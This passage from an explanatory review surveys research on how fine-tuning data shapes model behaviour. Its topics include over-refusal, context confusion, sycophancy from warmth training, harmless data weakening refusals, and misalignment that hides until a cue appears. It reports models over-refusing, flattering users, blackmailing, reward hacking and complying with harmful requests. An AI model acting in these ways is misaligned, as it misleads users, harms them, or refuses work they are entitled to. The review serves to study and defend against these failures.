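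To reduce over-refusal more widely, the researchers wrote almost 12,000 harmless questions with dangerous-sounding words. Adding these to the training data considerably lowered the over-refusal rate on XSTest. However, ten of the 18 question types closely match XSTest's own ten, so the improvement comes partly from training on questions similar to those in the test. A benchmark with other kinds of misleading wording would be a better check.

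The source of the helpful answers also matters. When the researchers replaced general-purpose answers from an outside dataset with answers that Qwen3-8B had written to the same questions, over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, while unsafe answers became slightly more common. A model judge had checked the new answers but not the old ones, so the source may not explain the whole difference.

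### Right answers that become wrong elsewhere

Refusals aren't the only good answers that spread too far. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* tests three kinds of advice that are right in one setting and wrong in another:

- Choosing animals for breeding by sex is normal, but choosing people for a job or a mentor by gender usually isn't.
- Scientists should often keep and share their research data, but an app shouldn't do the same with its users' data.
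- An account of a boxing match can describe punches, but advice to a teacher about a fight between pupils should aim to prevent injury.

For each kind, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 1,000 training questions with appropriate answers and 1,000 test questions from the setting where the same behaviour would be wrong. A model judge removed the training answers it considered misaligned, usually less than 1%. The researchers then trained four small open models with SFT, and the judge scored the misalignment of their test answers from 0 to 100. The table gives the percentage of answers that scored at least 70, before and after training.

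| Test setting | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 0.6 → 34.4 | 1.6 → 29.2 | 3.0 → 43.6 | 3.4 → 51.1 |
| Privacy | 1.0 → 11.9 | 0.2 → 15.3 | 2.4 → 31.2 | 2.2 → 28.2 |
| Physical safety | 6.9 → 18.3 | 6.3 → 17.0 | 25.8 → 31.4 | 20.9 → 27.2 |

One training example is about whether a wildlife survey should filter out background signals before storing its recordings, and the answer given is to keep the raw sound. The matching test question is whether a smart-home service should get consent before keeping background sound from people's houses. Llama-3-8B originally answered yes. After training, it recommended keeping the raw recordings because background noise can reveal when people are at home, but added that the homeowner should control the archive. The judge gave this answer a score of 78, not far above the threshold.

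The trained models' answers in the published examples are also much shorter, which leaves less room for safeguards. Length can't be the main explanation, though, because the effect mostly stayed within the matching setting. Models trained on research data or physical danger, where the example answers are just as short, gave misaligned answers to at most 5.3% of the gender questions. No model gave misaligned answers to more than 2% of the standard questions for emergent misalignment, so a developer who ran only general tests would have missed the problem.

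These rates are probably higher than a developer would see in ordinary use, because GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the test questions to resemble the training questions. Rewording the test questions usually lowered the rates, though the rates mostly stayed well above their starting levels.

The researchers also looked for context confusion in Dolly, an existing public dataset. They picked 391 harmless examples that ask the model to choose between options, such as which foods to avoid on a keto diet. After training on these, Qwen3-8B recommended younger applicants when asked whether to prioritise younger or older ones in a fair hiring decision. Training on 391 random Dolly examples had a smaller effect on questions about fair treatment of groups.

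### Why would wildlife recordings affect advice about smart homes?

The explanation in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* is that the model represents the two questions similarly, so training on one also changes its response to the other. A simplified model with one layer shows how this works. Let a row of numbers $h$ represent the training question, and let the layer multiply it by a matrix $W$ to produce $hW$. One step of training changes the matrix by

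$$\Delta W=-\eta\,h^{\top}g$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. For a new question with representation $h'$, the output changes by

$$h'\Delta W=-\eta\,(h'\cdot h)\,g$$

Training a model on one question also moves its output for a new question in the same direction, by an amount that depends on how much the model's representations of the two questions overlap. If the representations have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.9, the output for the new question moves 90% as far. This happens whether or not the new question calls for the same kind of answer.

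Real models have many layers, so the researchers checked the idea experimentally. Before training, the representations of training and test questions were almost as similar as those of two training questions. Training then shifted both sets of representations in similar directions. When the researchers took the average shift for the training questions and added it to an untrained model's representations of the test questions, that model also gave misaligned answers.

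They then made the two sets of questions less similar during fine-tuning by subtracting the average representation of the test questions from the representations of the training questions. This substantially reduced misalignment in most cases. The models still learned most of the training data, but their final loss was higher (1.32, compared with 0.94 for ordinary training), so weaker learning may explain part of the reduction.

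Over-refusal may work in much the same way. Xue and colleagues found that, in a model's internal representations, the harmless questions it refused were closer to the refusal triggers than the ones it answered.

### Checking each example isn't enough

A reviewer could approve all 1,000 answers about research data, and a model trained on them could still give bad advice about privacy. Each answer is sound, but nothing in the dataset shows where the advice stops applying.

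General safety data didn't reliably fix this. In the privacy experiment, adding 4,000 safe answers from a public dataset to the 1,000 training examples still left misalignment high. Good answers from the affected setting worked much better. About 50 were enough to bring the misalignment rate for privacy back to where it started, and 25 were enough for gender equality. For physical safety, the Llama models needed 10 and the Qwen models 50. These examples came from the same generated collection as the test questions, so a developer with less closely matched examples may need more.

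Putting good examples in the prompt also nearly eliminated the problem in most cases, without retraining. A general reminder that appropriate behaviour depends on context had mixed results and sometimes made the answers worse.

For each lesson, curators should therefore identify cases where the same advice would be wrong, and include some of them. For the antidepressant collection, this would mean adding allergic reactions and other emergencies in which the user should stop a drug immediately. For firmware, it could mean adding a pump controller fault so dangerous that waiting for a staged update would do more harm than updating every device tonight.

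The hard part is thinking of the right settings, but the representation account suggests a way to search for them. A developer could compare how the starting model represents the training questions with how it represents a large, varied collection of other questions. Experts could then review the closest matches for cases that need a different answer. This would still need testing, but it would take less work than discovering the problem after release.

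### Does warmth make models less accurate?

A desirable trait can also do harm when it brings another habit with it. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had chatbot replies from real conversations rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. The dataset contained 1,617 conversations, according to their preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

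The warm models had higher error rates than the original models on all four tests of factual accuracy, by 7.4 percentage points on average. On medical questions, the increase was 8.6 points. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. When one user said they were feeling down and that the Earth was flat, a warm model offered sympathy and agreed that the Earth was flat.

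Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except in the smallest model. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before.

In a control experiment, the researchers rewrote the same replies in a cold style and trained three of the models on them. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models, which is good evidence that the warm rewriting caused the loss of accuracy. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) objects that the training data may have reduced accuracy whatever the tone, and calls for a control trained on the same conversations with the tone unchanged. The cold control answers much of this objection but not all of it, because the direct, concise style might itself improve accuracy and so hide some of the loss caused by the data.

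A model can be trained to be warm without being trained to agree with users. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, point out that empathetic training data is usually treated as all alike. They rewrote conversations so that the users were blunt and argumentative while the assistant stayed warm and tried to calm things down. Ordinary warmth training had made two of four models easier to jailbreak. With the rewritten conversations, all four became harder to jailbreak than before any fine-tuning, and their language still became warmer. Rewriting only the users' messages recovered much of the safety but lost the warmth.

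The explanation for this result is the same as for boundary data. The model is trained on warm conversations where the assistant doesn't simply go along with the user, so it is less likely to link warmth with compliance. However, the published example of a safe answer is not very reassuring, because when asked how to torture someone, the model says it isn't sure what the user means and offers to help if they explain.

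### Helpful assistants that share too much

*Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 3,000 office tasks, such as scheduling meetings and finding documents. Each task had two equally effective answers. In one, the assistant asked before looking through the user's emails and files. In the other, it used whatever information it needed without asking, which was appropriate for its role as a personal assistant.

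The models were then tested on 493 unrelated scenarios about whether to share private information. Training on the more independent assistant cut accuracy by an average of 70% relative to the original models, while training on the assistant that asked first cut it by less than 1.5%. Since the tasks were the same, the difference must come from how the assistant treated information. The good answer here depends on a permission that the new setting doesn't give.

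Ordinary data had a smaller effect in the same direction. Privacy accuracy fell by 20% to 24% after training on a public collection of empathetic conversations, and by 17% to 19% after training on customer-support conversations. Training on school maths problems made little difference. Scores on a test of harmful agent tasks changed by at most 2%, so again a standard safety test would not have revealed the problem. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* suggests that this may be a special case of context confusion, but nobody has shown that the mechanism is the same.

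### Correcting one trait can damage another

A developer might try to correct a model that agrees too much by telling it to put accuracy first. *FIGS* (2026) tested this with a system prompt on eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. All eight became less sycophantic, but seven also failed more often to acknowledge a user's feelings or views when that was the right response. About half of these new failures were severe. On a smaller set of conversations, two of four models still failed more often in this way when the prompt explicitly allowed warmth.

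These results come from prompts, so training might work differently. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) raises a related concern, that a model made less sycophantic may also become less likely to revise its answer when the user gives it a good reason. A useful set of good answers would therefore include replies to users who are wrong and upset, users who are right and upset, and users who correct a real mistake.

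*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) measured how bringing out one trait in a model changes others, and found strong links between seemingly unrelated traits. The links often ran mainly in one direction. For example, making models spiteful changed their reasoning style much more than changing their reasoning style made them spiteful. Self-preservation was the concerning trait that harmless traits most often increased, yet few curators would think to test for it after training a model on a harmless trait.

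## Does the improvement last, and can good answers undo bad training?

Training usually continues after a developer has taught a model to behave well. The developer may run more RL to improve its coding, and customers may fine-tune it on their own data. Some users will also write prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour. Any of these could undo the improvement.

### Hostile prompts

Jagadeesh and colleagues took the model they had trained on good conduct in many domains and put a persona description before each test conversation. One persona was a bad medical adviser, overconfident and careless about emergencies. Another encouraged forbidden answers about mental health, and a third was a careful medical adviser. The table gives average scores on five health and mental-health evaluations, where higher is better.

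| Persona in the prompt | Comparison model | Model trained on good conduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Bad medical adviser | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Forbidden mental-health answers | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Careful medical adviser | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The bad medical persona lowered the comparison model's score by 0.251 and the trained model's by 0.119. The careful persona raised both models' scores by about 0.09, so the trained model hadn't simply become less responsive to instructions.

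The comparison model had the same amount of RL on standard data, so the good-conduct conversations are the likely cause of the difference. However, all five evaluations concern health, which was one of the training domains. The trained model also refuses more often in general, and refusing to play a dangerous doctor may score better than playing one.

### Harmful fine-tuning

Jagadeesh and colleagues then fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, which can cause emergent misalignment. The table shows how far each score fell.

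| Test | Fall in the comparison model | Fall in the model trained on good conduct |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models became much worse at medicine, but in the trained model the damage spread much less to other subjects.

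This result is harder to interpret than the one for prompts because the comparison model is different. It had not been through the RL run, whereas the trained model had completed a full run. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a long RL run of any kind might make a model harder to change.

They already had the model needed for a fair test, the one from the prompt experiment, which had the same amount of RL on standard data alone. If bad medical advice also lowered that model's general misalignment score by only 0.08, the good-conduct data would explain none of the resistance on that test, whereas a drop of 0.36 would mean the data explained nearly all of it.

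### Does good behaviour survive more RL?

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether their gains would last by running RL on four versions of a small Claude model, using tasks aimed at harmlessness. The first version had only ordinary fine-tuning before RL. The other three were first trained on documents about Claude's constitution. One of them then had ordinary fine-tuning, another was trained on high-quality conversations about harmlessness, and the third was trained on conversations about the model's own values.

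The versions that were better aligned at the start kept their lead throughout RL on the honeypots, on questions about the constitution and on an automated audit. They led in admirable behaviour as well as in avoiding bad behaviour. RL raised the models' recall of the constitution but not their scores on open-ended questions about values.

This was a fairly easy test, because the RL rewarded the same kind of behaviour that the earlier training had taught. A harder test would use RL tasks that reward cheating. In the invented trading world of Baines and colleagues, a small share of contrary examples undid most of what the model had learned from documents.

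Released Claude models go through RL for other abilities. Kutasov and colleagues report that these models have scored perfectly on the blackmail test since Haiku 4.5, whereas Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of runs. But Haiku 4.5 was trained on close copies of the test, and the scenario is now well known, so the perfect scores are weak evidence that the improvement lasts.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals

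Customers often fine-tune chat models on ordinary, harmless questions and answers, but this may still make the models more willing to help with harmful requests. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in eight open chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, each trained on up to five harmless datasets with three random seeds.

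Of the 138 resulting models, 84 complied with harmful requests at least 10 percentage points more often than before. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct originally refused to explain how to rob a bank. After training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions and answers, it began to plan the robbery. After the same amount of training on school maths problems instead, it still refused.

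The type of data made a large difference. With the standard training recipe, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs on the seven main models, by a median of 22 points. Maths problems and medical exam questions mostly did little harm, but the maths problems raised harmful compliance in one model by 23 to 35 points. Changing only the random seed could also shift harmful compliance by as much as 26 points.

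A model might refuse less often because it can no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it still can but acts on the difference less often. To find out which, the researchers used probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. They fitted each probe on the original model's activations, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

At the end of the user's request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before in all 138 models, including one that complied with 92% of the harmful requests. But at the last token before the answer, the two kinds of request had moved closer together. In the models with weakened refusals, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at this point. Harmful compliance had risen more in models where the two kinds were closer together.

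So these models still contained the information they needed to refuse. The probes can't show whether the models used it, or whether the change just before the answer caused the extra compliance. The near-perfect results depended partly on where the requests came from. On requests from other collections, the probe at the end of the request kept a median of 84% of its original separation in the models with weakened refusals, compared with 46% for the probe just before the answer.

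### Mixing in safety examples

If a model can still recognise harmful requests, training it on a few examples of refusals might be enough to keep it safe. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) added safety examples to 20,000 harmless ones from Alpaca and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the mixture. They compared random safety examples with a chosen set that contained only refusals of harmful requests, spread evenly across different kinds of harm. The table gives the percentage of adversarial prompts that got an unsafe answer.

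| Safety examples added | Random | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 58 | about 58 |
| 50 | 50.7 | 46.9 |
| 150 | 27.4 | 20.4 |
| 500 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 6.3 |

The harm score, on a separate scale from 0 to 4, fell from 2.37 with no safety examples to 1.48 with 150 random ones and 1.19 with 150 carefully selected ones. Selection therefore helps most when a developer can add only a few examples. Adding examples beyond 500 improved safety only slightly, while refusals of harmless XSTest questions kept rising.

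Pham and colleagues describe this as preventing a model from forgetting its safety training, but they don't say whether their Llama 2 was the safety-trained chat version. If it wasn't, the examples may have taught refusals for the first time. The method also seems to help models that had already had post-training. In Llama 3 Instruct, doubling the number of random safety examples from 50 to 100 cut the harm score from 1.28 to 0.83.

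*DataRx* (2026), however, found that mixing in random safety examples protected models very inconsistently when the main data taught a specific task. It also found that such task data can make models less safe, whereas Cao and colleagues found that most of their task data did little harm. Different training settings may explain the disagreement.

Another approach is to remove the harmless examples that make a model less safe. *DataShield* (2026) scores each example by how far it shifts the model's internal representations towards compliance. Models trained on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples were safer on several benchmarks than before fine-tuning. This fits the shift Cao and colleagues saw just before the model's answer, although neither result shows that the shift causes the loss of safety.

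### Repair with a few hundred good answers

Good answers can also repair a model after bad training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes a GPT-4o model that became broadly misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Fine-tuning it on about 120 examples of secure code cut its misaligned answers to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. The same number of training steps on correct health advice cut them to 0.5%, even though the misalignment came from training on code.

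The persona explanation predicts this, because if insecure code made a bad character more active, good answers in any domain should make it less active. But the model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The researchers suggest that good answers from another domain mainly suppress the broad misbehaviour and leave in place more of what the model learned from the insecure code. On a wider set of tests, all kinds of misbehaviour declined, but some were still above their original level after 180 steps.

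A repaired model may also be easy to damage again. Rao and colleagues trained a model alternately on bad and good financial advice. At first, about 40 good answers seemed to repair the model, and a second round of bad advice had little effect. But the good answers were longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers corrected for this, the second round misaligned the model again.

Models trained directly to help with harmful requests can be harder to repair. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) alternated harmful and corrective training over five rounds. Corrective training on Anthropic's early preference data on helpfulness and harmlessness lowered Llama 3.1's unsafety score only from 0.74 to 0.63 in the first round, and in later rounds the score settled at about 0.77. The harmful dataset itself, with the preferred and rejected answers swapped, worked best for repair, but even that did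 not exactly reverse the damage.

The type of bad behaviour also matters. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) gave open models various faults, then trained them on the models' own answers. Most of their methods favoured answers that were consistent in some way, and none used curated good answers. In the main experiments, emergent misalignment fell in 72% of runs and reward hacking in 63%, but sycophancy in only 25%. The sycophantic answers followed a rigid pattern of validation and praise, so selecting for consistency probably reinforced them, whereas the reward hacking took many forms.

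Africa and Mani also trained each model on its own answers, using one unselected answer per question. This cut reward hacking by an average of 7.1 points, emergent misalignment by 0.8 points and sycophancy by 0.7 points. Repair experiments should include a similar control, since some improvement can occur without any good examples, and should also check for new problems. Training on the models' own answers increased harmful compliance on another safety test in 489 of 494 runs, from an average score of 0.003 to 0.113.

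### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) argue that a repair can hide bad behaviour without removing it. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless chat answers. After training on all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to eight standard questions.

They then asked the same questions with a system prompt that told the model to write its answer as a Python string inside a template. The prompt resembled the format of the bad training data but didn't mention security or ask for anything harmful. With this cue, the rate of misaligned answers was about ten times as high, at 0.41%.

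That is still a very low rate, about ten bad answers out of 2,400 (100 answers to each of eight questions in three training runs). The original GPT-4o gave none, so some effect of the bad training remained, but training on good answers had removed nearly all of it.

The gap was far larger when the researchers mixed the good and bad data together instead of using the good data afterwards.

| Share of insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o, standard questions | GPT-4o, with the coding cue | GPT-4.1, standard questions | GPT-4.1, with the coding cue |
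|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

On the standard questions, the models look almost equally safe whether insecure code is 20% of the training data or nearly all of it. With the coding cue, even the model trained on the 20% mixture misbehaves a lot, and the misbehaviour isn't limited to code.

The order of training may matter because a mixture of bad code and good chat rewards the model for behaving badly around code and well in conversation, which fits both kinds of data. Training only on bad answers doesn't reward it for behaving well elsewhere. If the good answers come afterwards, the model no longer sees bad code, so nothing in the new data rewards it for keeping the bad behaviour.

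A subject can cue misaligned answers, just as a format can. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes in which the fish dishes, 20% of the total, contained poison and the rest were safe. The model then gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

They also retested a control from the original research on emergent misalignment, in which users asked for insecure code to use in teaching. GPT-4.1 had seemed unaffected by this training, but it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test prompts also mentioned a class and a legitimate purpose. GPT-4o barely showed the effect.

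Some cues are much harder to guess. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during training that explains the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to show it without the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model later misbehaved even when the prompt told it to be "maximally truth-seeking". In a separate experiment on false trivia answers, adding written reasoning to the training data cut misbehaviour under the original instruction from 18.4% to 3.1%. When the researchers removed the reasoning and kept only the answers, the rate was 6.3%, so about four-fifths of the benefit is hard to credit to the reasoning.

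Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic study that is closer to real development. In it, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave safety training to models that had learned to cheat during RL. Misalignment disappeared on tests that resembled chat, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests of agents. The safety training had used prompts like those in the chat tests.

### Looking for what remains

A developer who repairs a model should therefore test it on prompts that resemble the bad training data in subject, format and instructions. Suppose the bad data included scripts that installed pump firmware without keeping the old version. Training on good health answers might make the model careful in conversation, but the developer would still need to ask it for another installation script and check whether the script keeps the old firmware.

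This is difficult when nobody knows which data was bad. Dubiński and colleagues suggest using a wider range of standard tests, or search tools such as SURF, though either could miss an unknown cue.

Measurements inside the model could help decide where to search. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the "toxic persona" feature was more active in a model that had learned reward hacking, even though the model gave no misaligned answers on the main test. The probes used by Cao and colleagues can also rank fine-tuned versions of one model by how much their refusals have weakened, without generating any answers.

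Developers should repeat these tests after every later round of training, including training on harmless data. Results can vary so much between random seeds that developers need to test the exact version they plan to release.

In OpenAI's experiment with bad medical advice, the model first trained on good conduct still learned to give much worse medical answers, while its general alignment scores fell only a little. The earlier training may have prevented broad misalignment, or confined it to prompts that look medical. A test with cues, such as asking the general questions in the style of a medical consultation, would also help to show which happened.
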